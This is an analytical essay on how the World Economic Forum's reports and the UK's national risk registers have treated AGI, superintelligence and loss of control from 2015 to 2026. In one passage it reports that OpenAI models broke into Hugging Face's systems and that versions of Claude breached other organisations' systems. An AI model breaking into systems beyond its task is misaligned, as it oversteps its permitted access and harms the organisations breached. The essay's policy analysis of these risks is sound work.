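# Whether preparing for machines with greater-than-human general intelligence belongs in mainstream risk assessments

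## What risk assessments do and what general machine intelligence means

A risk assessment is a document in which a government or organisation sets down what could go wrong, how bad it would be and usually how likely it is, so that people can decide beforehand where to put effort. Most entries are familiar, such as floods, power cuts, cyber attacks and epidemics. *The Global Risks Report 2017* (World Economic Forum, 2017) gave part of a chapter to a less familiar subject, the debate about "whether and how to prepare" for machines with greater general intelligence than humans. The Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, writes the report for people who run companies and ministries.

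Whether machines with greater-than-human general intelligence belong in a risk assessment depends on the purpose of the assessment, which varies widely, and on what "belong" means, which can range from a paragraph of discussion to dedicated funding.

### Surveys, registers and emerging-risk reports

The World Economic Forum bases its report on a perception survey, which asks selected experts and leaders how severe they think each risk on a list is. For *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum collected 1,564 responses in August and September 2025 and kept 1,302. Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia and 10% from government. They rated the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum took a simple average of the ratings. A separate question asked which one risk was most likely to cause a global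 crisis in 2026.

This procedure doesn't measure how often anything happens. A high rank means that many of the people polled are worried, but it isn't a probability, and the Forum itself says it isn't making predictions. The NC State ERM Initiative (2026) suggests in *Executive Takeaways from the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2026* that company executives can use the results to ask what each risk would mean for their own organisation. Other surveys cover shorter periods. The insurer Allianz (2026), for example, polled 3,338 risk management experts about the coming year only.

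A risk register is a list of risks, each scored for likelihood and impact, that a government or organisation uses to plan. The UK publishes one, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026*, as the public version of a classified document called the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk is assigned to a department or agency, which must estimate its likelihood and impact, and experts from industry, charities and academia then challenge the estimates. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. It covers only the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for malicious threats, which change faster. Its readers are emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. As the Royal Academy of Engineering explains in *Building resilience*, government departments use the underlying assessment to write response plans and develop the capacity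 to carry them out, and so do local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and other local responders.

Insurers write emerging-risk reports to find harms that nobody has priced yet. The reinsurer Swiss Re (2025) publishes one called SONAR every year for businesses and other insurers. It picked eight risks for the 2025 edition because they were new, fast-moving or urgent. An earlier edition defined an emerging risk as one that is new or changing, hard to quantify, and not yet sufficiently taken into account by business (Insurance Journal, 2015). Such reports tend to have long horizons and coarse ratings. The CRO Forum, an insurance industry group, looks five years ahead and beyond and rates risks as low, medium or high, according to Insurance Insider's *CRO Forum adds biodiversity, mental health and inequality to risk radar*.

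Being hard to measure therefore helps a risk qualify for an emerging-risk report but can keep it out of a register. An internal UK method paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives lack of evidence as one ground for leaving a risk unscored. Anyone who proposes including AGI in "risk assessments" needs to specify which kind.

Some risk assessments fit more than one category. For example, two actuarial societies survey risk professionals every year about emerging risks, which makes their work both a perception survey and an emerging-risk report. The 2026 round polled 350 professionals on 17 risks, according to *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* (Li, 2026).

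### How a register scores a risk

The owner of a risk starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is a basis for planning rather than a forecast. The UK's scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

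The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario occurs at least once within the two or five years, and the harm it would do. For a malicious threat, the owner estimates the chance by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Harm covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the environment and international relations. Each estimate becomes a score from 1 to 5, and the two scores determine the risk's position on a grid. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) set out the scales as follows, with deaths and economic cost as two example measures of impact. The likelihood and impact scores are independent of each other and share a table only for convenience.

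| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are roughly logarithmic, and each likelihood band represents a chance about five times that of the band below. This lets planners plot a rail accident and a nuclear accident on the same chart. The UK government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places a future pandemic near the top of both scales, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, which is a 5–25% chance. That estimate is for a severe outbreak in which up to half the population falls ill, and a milder pandemic would need its own.

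The grid's top impact band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed two million would both score 5 for deaths. The grid therefore cannot distinguish a national catastrophe from the end of the nation.

The grid also suits events better than trends. The UK government calls a risk acute when it is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-running pressure that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Antimicrobial resistance is chronic because it develops gradually, but it could make an acute risk worse. If a pandemic arrived after antibiotics had stopped working, more people would die of secondary infections. Likelihood scores work less well for chronic risks, so the government uses a separate method to assess them. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic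 risks, including the effects of AI.

General machine intelligence doesn't fit neatly under either heading, acute or chronic. For example, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It would be an acute event if it happened in an afternoon, but it would look chronic almost throughout if people gradually handed over decisions for twenty years, until they could no longer take them back.

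### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does a particular job or makes choices within a limited set of parameters. The World Economic Forum's examples in 2017 included trading stocks, writing sports summaries and keeping a car in its lane. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Machines with "greater general intelligence than humans", as the Forum describes them, would therefore all be AGI, and any that were far enough ahead would also be superintelligent. Authors define these terms differently, and some doubt that AGI is a useful category.

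Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Because the term is relative, some models always qualify. An assessor can name today's frontier models and test them. To say that one of them is AGI, the assessor has to set a threshold and then judge whether the model has crossed it.

These terms don't rank systems by how dangerous they are. The Forum cited the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, sudden plunges in prices in which automated trading played a part, to illustrate how narrow systems can have effects that nobody anticipated. A trading program handles only prices and orders, but it can do damage because it acts faster than people can follow and has direct access to a real market. A bank could list many such systems in its risk register without mentioning AGI.

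The Forum's 2017 report defined AGI differently, as "the equivalent of human-level awareness". This confuses awareness with capability. A system is aware if it has any experiences at all, whereas its capability is what it can do, which people can test from outside. Neither implies the other. A mouse is very probably aware but cannot read a contract. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's second-best human player of the board game Go in 2016, and people could record that result without settling whether the program was aware.

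The risk a machine poses depends on what it can do, whether or not it is conscious. An example from Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in a contribution to the same report, illustrates this, though he may not have intended it to. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin of victory. Rickli argued that an autonomous weapon with that objective would treat a victory that killed one adversary and a victory that killed 1,000 as equally good. Such a weapon would need a goal and the means to pursue it, but not consciousness. In another contribution, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of machines that might "exceed human capabilities", an idea more useful to planners than the Forum's definition. A company that took that definition literally would be waiting for evidence of machine consciousness, and could keep waiting however much the machines'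 capabilities changed.

### Discussed, scored, planned for

A risk can belong in an assessment in three senses. Authors may discuss it as a possibility, without committing anyone to anything. Assessors may score it, giving it its own entry with a rating and, in a register, an owner who must defend the rating. Or planners may adopt it as a planning assumption, which means they suppose it will happen, work out what they would need, and spend money on getting it. An argument that establishes one of these doesn't establish the others; if serious people worry about a risk, that is a decent reason to discuss it but a poor reason to build a stockpile.

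Before 2020, pandemic influenza belonged in risk assessments in every sense. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015) discussed human diseases, placed them on its risk matrices and described planning by government and emergency responders. Until 2023 the government also based its worst case for any pandemic on an influenza-like illness, reasoning that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for other diseases spread by the respiratory route.

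Then a coronavirus caused a pandemic. In his foreword to the UK government's 2025 register, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire had shown the country to be less prepared than it should have been. So a place in the register, even in the strongest sense, does not guarantee readiness. A plan also depends on the scenario used to write it. The reasoning about overlap was reasonable, since respiratory diseases do share a good deal, but it tied preparation for a whole class of events to one member of the class. The government has since begun to use several scenarios for a risk where one would mislead, and its current pandemic entry allows for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified.

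Planning for a risk can lag far behind scoring it. Severe space weather, the solar storms that can disrupt power grids and satellites, has an entry in the UK register. Yet the National Audit Office, in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond, including whether they would use a specific plan or a generic one. It also found that exercises to test the plans had been limited.

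Planning may also give some protection against risks that have not been scored or listed in an assessment. The UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and maintains stockpiles and response teams for use regardless of the cause. Whether this would be enough for AGI depends on whether the harm would resemble anything the generic plans cover.

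Giving a risk a *sustained* place means that assessors review it in every edition, rather than covering it once in a special chapter. Each review must be able to change the assessment, including by removing the risk. In the 2025 register, the UK government raised the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3. In 2026, after further analysis, it raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5. In a parliamentary answer headed *National Security*, the security minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said that both the register and the classified assessment behind it were under continual review. The World Economic Forum keeps the basic concept of each risk in its survey broadly stable from year to year so that readers can compare editions, and it lets respondents nominate risks that they think are missing.

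Risks can also drop out of the public record. The UK government last included chronic risks in its public register in 2020 and did not publish its first dedicated analysis of them until July 2025.

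## General-intelligence machines in business risk reports since 2015

### How the idea arrived

The World Economic Forum had discussed machines more intelligent than people before the 2017 report, in its 2015 edition. That edition included emerging technology among its featured risks and covered AI in Box 2.8. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge quoted the main passages in a note welcoming the attention.

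The Forum cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and substantially smarter machines a few years or decades later. Drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it explained that the people who build such a machine may give it a goal that differs subtly from what they want. The machine might then use every available resource to pursue that goal, and they might be no more able to stop it than chimpanzees are to stop humans. The Forum thought it unlikely that advanced AI would suddenly become conscious and malicious, as in films.

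None of this depends on the machine being conscious, so the Forum's 2017 definition of AGI as human-level awareness was worse than its earlier account.

The Forum also wrote in 2015 that some risks from new technology "could be existential", meaning they could endanger the future of human life. It singled out fields such as AI and synthetic biology because nobody can fully assess their risks in a laboratory before people start using them. The same part of the report covered gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population. CSER recorded the Forum's specific proposal that scientists and regulators agree in advance on a regime to govern gene-drive research, testing and release.

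In the same year, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong compiled *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation. AI had its own entry, alongside risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The list selected for the worst conceivable outcomes, so it could show readers how bad Pamlin and Armstrong thought AI might get, but not whether a company should worry about AI more than about a strike or a data breach.

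The idea reached business readers through few people. Russell supplied the argument in 2015 and wrote a box on the same problem for the 2017 report. When the World Economic Forum introduced AGI in 2017, it cited a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it cited both Bostrom and Armstrong on the danger of depending on AI decisions that nobody fully understands. CSER praised the 2015 report for reinforcing the message of Bostrom and Russell, both of whom advised CSER. This overlap doesn't make the argument wrong, and Russell co-wrote the field's leading textbook, but the same worry appeared in several documents within two years without being several independent findings. The survey of scientists added different evidence, but the Forum reported only when they expected human-level AI, not how many of them expected it to do harm.

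### The 2017 chapter

Two members of the Forum's staff, Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, wrote the chapter on AI in the 2017 report. Most of the chapter concerns narrow AI. They report that investment in AI start-ups had grown from $282 million in 2011 to about $2.4 billion in 2015, and that AI had already found overlooked indicators of breast cancer in images of tumours. They also point out that a bug that is a nuisance in a phone app could be fatal in a weapon or a navigation system, and mention an experimental AI account on Twitter that its owners had to take down because of its remarks.

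Some experts had proposed running powerful AI in a "sandbox", an experimental space with no connection to outside systems. Davis and Philbeck objected that commercial services already depended on being connected. The legal assistant ROSS needed online databases, and TextRunner, a program for extracting facts from web pages, succeeded because its makers let it explore the web unsupervised. Their objection bears on AGI too, because the simplest way to contain a machine already conflicted with what made machines useful, and it's hard to see why that would change as they became more capable.

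Davis and Philbeck reported predictions about AGI from scholars, philosophers, futurists and technology enthusiasts, with dates "ranging from the 2030s to never". They didn't say whose record or reasons were better, and they gave no likelihood. A planner can't do much with this range, since it is compatible with both starting work immediately and never starting.

The early end of the range matters because the World Economic Forum's 2017 report defined a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could do significant harm to several countries or industries within the next ten years. Respondents answered that year's survey in September and October 2016, so their ten years ended in 2026, before the earliest date that Davis and Philbeck gave. If those dates were right, AGI did not yet meet the Forum's definition, however dangerous it might be. It could appear in a chapter about the future,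 but it did not qualify for the survey. The ten-year outlook in the 2026 edition runs to 2036, so AGI could now qualify even if nobody had revised the old predictions.

Davis and Philbeck argued that AGI might be possible, that it might work out how to improve itself into a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence might pursue goals that turn out to be incompatible with the continued existence of humankind. Given this, they wrote, "it may be prudent – or even morally obligatory" to consider feasible scenarios and how people might avoid the threats in them.

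Each of the three steps in Davis and Philbeck's argument is only a possibility, so the probability of all three could be very small. Their conclusion still mostly holds, because they recommend only considering the scenario. That takes a few people a few days, which even a very small probability justifies when everyone could die. The same reasoning would not justify a large government budget. That would depend on the size of the probability, which Davis and Philbeck did not discuss. They also did not explain the moral part of their argument. Presumably they meant that a company may gamble with its own survival but has no right to gamble with other people's.

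Davis and Philbeck ended more calmly, writing that superintelligent systems "remain, for now, only a theoretical threat". This was true in that no such system existed, but "theoretical" can also suggest that a threat isn't serious, and an executive might well have read it that way. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that some consequences of AI would be difficult to regulate in advance and might be "beyond governance once they occur". If that is true of superintelligence, it would be too late to act once the threat was no longer theoretical.

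The Forum raised the debate about preparing but recommended only that people think about it. In 2015, its advice on gene drives had specified who should agree on what, and at which stages. For AGI, it named no body to consider the question and no sign that should prompt anyone to do more. The AI chapter's concrete example of governance is a 116-page policy guide on automated vehicles from the US Department of Transportation, which doesn't address AI directly.

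### What the 2017 survey measured

The 2017 report also included survey results on AI. The World Economic Forum received 989 responses and dropped those that were less than half complete, which left 745. About 47% of these respondents worked in business, and 16% gave technology as their field of expertise, compared with 36% for economics. A special set of questions covered twelve emerging technologies, from 3D printing to geoengineering. Respondents estimated how likely each was to bring significant benefits within ten years, and how likely it was to bring severe negative consequences.

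Respondents were optimistic on the whole. The average answer for benefits corresponded to a likelihood of 55–75%, and the average for severe harm to 25–45%. No technology scored higher for harm than for benefit. AI and robotics, which the Forum treated as one technology, scored above average on both.

Respondents then picked the three technologies that most needed better governance. More than 40% picked AI and robotics, and more than 40% picked biotechnologies. If respondents had chosen three of the twelve at random, each technology would have been picked about 25% of the time, so the preference for these two was clear but not overwhelming. Governments already regulated biotechnology heavily, if slowly, while AI mostly fell under rules written for other purposes, such as data protection or the certification of household products.

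The Forum described the technology to respondents as machines that can substitute for humans in tasks that involve thinking, multitasking and fine motor skills, and its examples included driverless vehicles. Respondents worried about lorry drivers' jobs would have given the same answer as those worried about human extinction, so the 40% does not measure concern about superintelligence specifically.

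The main list of 30 global risks was even less specific. Its closest entry, "Adverse consequences of technological advances", covered AI, geoengineering and synthetic biology together. A respondent who thought AI harmless but feared geoengineering could have given that entry the top score.

### AI gets its own entry

By 2024 the Forum listed AI as a separate risk, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and has kept the entry since. The ranks below come from the survey's severity ratings.

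| Edition | Risks on the list | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank | What the Forum examined at length about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 29th | 6th | Market power, unequal access, military escalation |
| 2025 | 33 | 31st | 6th | Political and social polarisation |
| 2026 | 33 | 30th | 5th | Jobs, loss of purpose, military use |

In all three editions, respondents ranked AI near the bottom for the next two years and near the top for the next ten. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* suggests that the short-term rank may be low because respondents think the harms are still distant, or because they see them as part of other, more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

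The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the entry measures what it seems to measure, but under the second it leaves out much of the concern about AI, because respondents have already expressed it under other headings.

The results were different when respondents to the same survey had to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, having been outside the top ten a year earlier, but only 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose it. Answers were so widely scattered that even the most popular choice, economic confrontation between states, got only 18%. A small group with a strong view can lift a risk into the top ten on a question like this while barely changing its average severity rating.

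AI's ranking also depends on who is surveyed. The Forum runs a second survey, which asks business executives about threats to their own countries over the next two years. The 2025 edition covered over 11,000 business leaders in 121 economies, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). For the 2026 edition, the Forum reports that executives in three countries ranked AI as the top national risk, and those in 20 countries put it in their top five. South-Eastern Asia ranked it fourth. The main survey ranked AI 30th over the same two-year period.

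### AGI in 2024 and its disappearance

The Forum discussed AI at length in the 2024 and 2026 editions, and comparing the two shows how its treatment of general intelligence changed.

The "AI in charge" section of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* mentions AGI once, among the concerns that respondents had raised, and defines it as "learning to accomplish any human or animal task". Unlike the 2017 definition, this one concerns ability, but it is very demanding. A system that could do the work of every lawyer, programmer and chemist would still not meet it if it couldn't also do physical tasks that animals can, such as climbing a tree.

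The other concerns on the list are misinformation, job losses, crime and cyberattacks, bias, the use of AI in critical decisions, and weapons. The Forum doesn't say how many respondents raised each concern, so the list shows only that some of them were concerned about AGI.

The rest of the section is mostly about power. The Forum argues that a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced AI because it takes huge capital, scarce talent and private stores of data. Widespread reliance on the same few models could then spread a single weakness through banks and public services. The gains from AI would go to people and countries that were already rich. The Forum's gravest warning is that if states built AI into their nuclear systems, the risk of escalation would rise significantly, "with potentially existential consequences". That danger comes from the speed of the decision and the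 destructive power of the weapon, so a machine far short of AGI would be enough to create it.

The Forum expected new risks from "self-improving generative AI models" that people give increasing control over the physical world. This resembles the second step of Davis and Philbeck's older argument, but the Forum doesn't extend it to superintelligence. The section's running text doesn't contain that word, nor does the Forum name loss of control as a risk there.

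The AI entry in the World Economic Forum's risk ranking had slipped from 29th to 31st over two years while companies and individuals were adopting the technology on a large scale, and the *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) warned that "complacency around the risks of such technologies should be avoided". The report examined AI mainly as a cause of polarisation and as something that speeds up biotechnology. AI ranked sixth on the ten-year list, but the three long treatments in the ten-year chapter went to pollution, biotechnology and ageing populations. A risk's rank evidently doesn't decide how many pages it gets, and judging by chapters alone, the Forum's concern about AI would seem to have fallen in 2025 and recovered in 2026.

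The 2026 section, "AI at large", contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The World Economic Forum mentions general intelligence once, in a passage on jobs, as something that would worsen a labour-market risk. If AI systems approached or achieved it, whole categories of cognitive and creative work could face automation, and societies might have months instead of years to adapt their schools, retraining and social protection. The Forum discussed timelines in a separate paper that year, but readers of the annual report would have found little on the subject.

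Loss of control, on the other hand, has become prominent. "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems", the Forum writes, and it describes how this could happen without a sudden leap in capability. AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure would take over one function after another, each time slightly reducing people's influence over the economy, culture and government. Control could also be lost faster through the use of AI agents to help develop further agents. Companies already do this, and the more they do it, the greater the risk that they stop understanding how their own systems work. Automating the research could also speed up progress and leave regulators further behind.

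This is a change from 2015. In Russell's argument, people lose control because they build something smarter than themselves and give it the wrong goal. The Forum's gradual version requires only that AI keeps improving and that people keep finding it convenient to delegate, so someone convinced that AGI will never exist could accept it in full.

A slow transfer of influence is harder to plan for because there is no single day on which a machine surpasses people. People could at least try to define such a day and agree what to do when it came. The Forum says the transfer could take place "over the next decade" but suggests no measure by which a government could tell how far along it was.

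Most of the recommendations at the end of the section don't address loss of control. The Forum wants governments and companies to pay for retraining, monitor labour markets as closely as financial ones, and widen access to AI. It also calls for coordination on minimum standards of safety and transparency, especially for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, which it says would need cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. Such standards would help against some forms of loss of control. But the Forum proposes no measure specifically against loss of control, which it calls the ultimate threat, while it proposes several against unemployment. This may be sensible, because governments know how to run retraining schemes, but it leaves loss of control about where AGI stood in 2017, as something grave to think about.

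### Why the rank says nothing about AGI

For several reasons, the rise to fifth place can't show that business leaders have come to fear general machine intelligence, whether or not that fear is justified.

The first is that respondents give one rating for all the adverse outcomes of AI, so the results can't show how much they worry about AGI. Suppose half of them have unemployment in mind and rate the entry 5 out of 7, while the other half have AGI in mind and also rate it 5. The average is 5, as it would be if nobody had thought of AGI. If worry about AGI rose by a point the next year and worry about jobs fell by a point, the average would still be 5.

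The Forum's second explanation for the AI entry's low two-year rank is that respondents record some of their worries about AI under war or misinformation. If this is right, the AI score misses some of the concern about AI, as well as mixing AGI with unrelated concerns.

Changes in rank can also mislead, because a risk rises whenever another falls past it. According to the World Economic Forum, natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth on the ten-year list between the 2025 and 2026 editions, while misinformation rose from fifth to fourth and AI from sixth to fifth. The fall of that one environmental risk accounts for all of AI's rise. Respondents may also have become more worried about AI, but its change in rank is not evidence that they did.

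Finally, the question now in use doesn't separate how bad a risk is from how likely it is. In 2017 respondents rated likelihood on one scale, from below 5% to above 95%, and impact on another, from minimal to catastrophic. The more recent wording, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's survey material, asks them to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk. Someone who thinks AGI has a 2% chance of arriving within ten years and would be catastrophic could have recorded both beliefs on the old scales, had AGI been on the list. On the new scale, the same person could fairly answer 7, for the severity of the event, or 1 or 2, for what is likely to happen. This ambiguity does little harm for floods, which happen all the time, but for AGI it could move an answer across nearly the whole scale.

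The Forum could easily separate the AI risks that its survey pools. It has already moved AI out of the general technology entry, and it could divide the AI entry too, with separate entries for job losses and loss of control. An entry for AGI would work less well, because respondents rating its severity would disagree about what AGI is. AGI had no entry of its own in the 2017, 2024, 2025 or 2026 surveys, and none of their scores can be used as a rating of AGI.

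### Insurers and company filings

Insurance firms have been involved in the World Economic Forum's report for years. Marsh & McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, and Zurich Insurance Group were its strategic partners in 2017. That year's edition looks at new technology partly as an insurer would, by asking who bears which risk. Its example is the driverless car. If driverless cars reduced accidents, demand for car insurance would plummet, and insurers would have to prepare for that. Insurers can estimate the effect of this disruption because they know how many accidents there are now and what they cost.

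The formats that insurers use for risk reports aren't well suited to AGI. Allianz's survey asks only about the coming year, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2030 and considered it the greatest danger in history would have no reason to mention it. Its absence would show only that risk managers don't expect it within twelve months. Swiss Re's SONAR report would in principle suit AGI better, but each edition covers only a handful of subjects, and leaving one out doesn't mean that Swiss Re considers the risk small. In both reports, a specific AI risk, such as liability for a faulty automated decision, is more likely to appear than AGI because an insurer can imagine the claim.

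Company filings have a different bias. A company listed in the United States must describe in its annual report the material factors that make investing in it risky. The readers are shareholders, who want to know what could hurt that company in particular. A catastrophe that ruined every company would give them no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. Lawyers also have an incentive to include any risk that might later lead to a lawsuit, because leaving it out could be expensive. A mention of AGI in a filing would therefore be weak evidence that the directors had planned for it, and the lack of a mention would be weak evidence that they had considered and dismissed it.

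## General-intelligence machines in government risk registers and expert reports

A government risk register should reveal more than a company filing, because a department has to defend each score and plan accordingly. The United Kingdom is a good case to examine in detail because it publishes much of its national assessment and its ministers have had to answer direct questions about loss of control.

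### AI in the UK register since 2023

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023, as a chronic risk. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security*, a news report for security managers, quoted the passage at length. The government wrote of "a range of potential risks" and of uncertainty about AI's effects, then described its plans for a summit on AI safety and a central function to monitor AI risks. The passage mentioned disinformation and the economy but otherwise gave little idea of how AI might harm the country. According to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), the opposition MP Darren Jones complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk.

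Three years later Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament. This edition, published on 14 July, still classes AI as a chronic risk, but the list of acute risks that AI might worsen has changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new scenarios for cyber attacks on water, police and data infrastructure. In the water scenario, an attacker infects a company's control systems with destructive malware, the company can no longer monitor or control its plant, and recovery takes several months. The UK government also added a "digital resilience failure", drawing on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the additions in the government's guide to the register involves an AI system acting outside human direction.

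AI enters the register indirectly. At every update, the owner of each acute risk has to show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with that risk and make it worse. The owner of a cyber-attack entry must therefore consider that AI can automate attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. This is a sensible way to handle misuse, because the harm comes through a risk that already has an owner.

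It suits loss of control less well, because assessors judge how likely an attack is by weighing the attackers' intent, and an AI agent that breaks into a network while pursuing some other task has no attacker behind it in the usual sense. Such cases have happened. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. An assessor could instead treat such an episode as an accident, but that would require adding a new accident scenario, which the government has not announced.

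### The public entry on AI

The UK government's fullest public treatment of the subject is the AI entry in its 2025 analysis of chronic risks. It reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks would aggravate which others, instead of assigning likelihood scores.

The entry focuses on frontier AI, but most of the harms it describes don't require systems much more capable than today's. These include biased decisions, poisoned training data, fraud, images of child abuse, disinformation, and job losses that could reduce income tax receipts. Two of the links to acute risks are graver, since people might use frontier AI to design biological weapons or to carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. Under "longer-term uncertainties", the government lists the effect on jobs and an arms race between countries, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

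The entry doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, though it does remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The omission is odd because the government reports in the same entry that the computing power used to train AI models is doubling every three to four months, and that capability has grown with it. One would expect the part about the future to cover where that growth leads, if only to explain why it might stop. The government didn't write that it had considered much more advanced systems and found them too unlikely, so the omission shouldn't be read as that judgment.

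The list of mitigations also omits part of the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that it describes as testing advanced systems and advising on their risks. According to the House of Lords Library, one AISI team designs and evaluates ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on keeping their behaviour in line with what people intend. The government is therefore funding work on a risk that its public entry doesn't mention.

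### The unpublished AI risk register

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply of 25 February, the security minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He referred to the chronic-risk entry and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He confirmed that this separate register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

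Loss of control is therefore in a UK government risk register, though not the public one. Jarvis's answer shows that officials have written scenarios down, but not how they scored them, what they took as the worst case, which department would take charge, or whether anyone has money to prepare. It also doesn't show that the scenarios involve AGI, since people could lose control of a much less capable system that had access to something important.

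The following week, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came closer to the subject of AGI in another written answer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". That is nearly a planning assumption, but he gave no scenario or budget for it.

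There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how an AI system could escape its controls might help someone cause an escape, and might expose weaknesses in particular companies' models. The UK government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the national register, but it publishes scored entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. A short scenario and a score for loss of control seem no more sensitive than those.

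Businesses therefore can't rely on the government's assumptions when preparing for loss of control. A company can look up how long the official river flood scenario lasts and which services would fail, but it has to invent its own scenario for loss of control and can't check whether that is milder or more extreme than the one officials use. It also shouldn't be reassured by the gap in the public register, because Jarvis's answer shows that this doesn't mean officials have dismissed the risk.

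The UK government advises businesses to bring together a mixed group of experts, choose several chronic risks, and write short scenarios in which those risks combine. The group keeps the most challenging scenario and follows it from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. It then works out what to change now, adapt to, exploit, continue or close down, and picks three priorities. The government's example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cyber security staff, but a company could equally build a scenario around an AI agent that its operators cannot stop.

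The advice to facilitators is that they should encourage people to reject nothing as too improbable, but should also redirect a discussion that becomes too utopian or dystopian, since the future will most likely be a mixture. Redirecting the discussion is reasonable for topics such as ageing populations or supply chains, but a strict application to AI could remove the cases that the exercise was meant to bring in.

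A company can't see when officials revise their scenarios, so it would also have to watch for new evidence itself. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, from BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, recommends such continuous monitoring for all risks.

### MI5's warning and what followed

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, used his annual threat update to raise the possibility of autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He said that MI5 and other agencies should already be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead, though he was on the whole a tech optimist and wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He added that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

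McCallum gave no probability and announced no new programme. The speech shows that MI5 takes the question seriously enough to work on it. It is less clear whether the speech adds independent evidence, because he didn't explain the basis for his concern and MI5 may have been reading the same researchers as everyone else.

Parliament responded mainly with questions. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025. In a question set down for debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron cited McCallum's warning and asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library noted in a briefing for peers that Labour had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By then the government had not published any such legislation, and the technology secretary, Liz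 Kendall, had told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas and not "a big all-encompassing bill".

Ministers became much blunter later in 2026. In October Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", as LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported, and said the government would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, complained to ITPro that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at its main measures, with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

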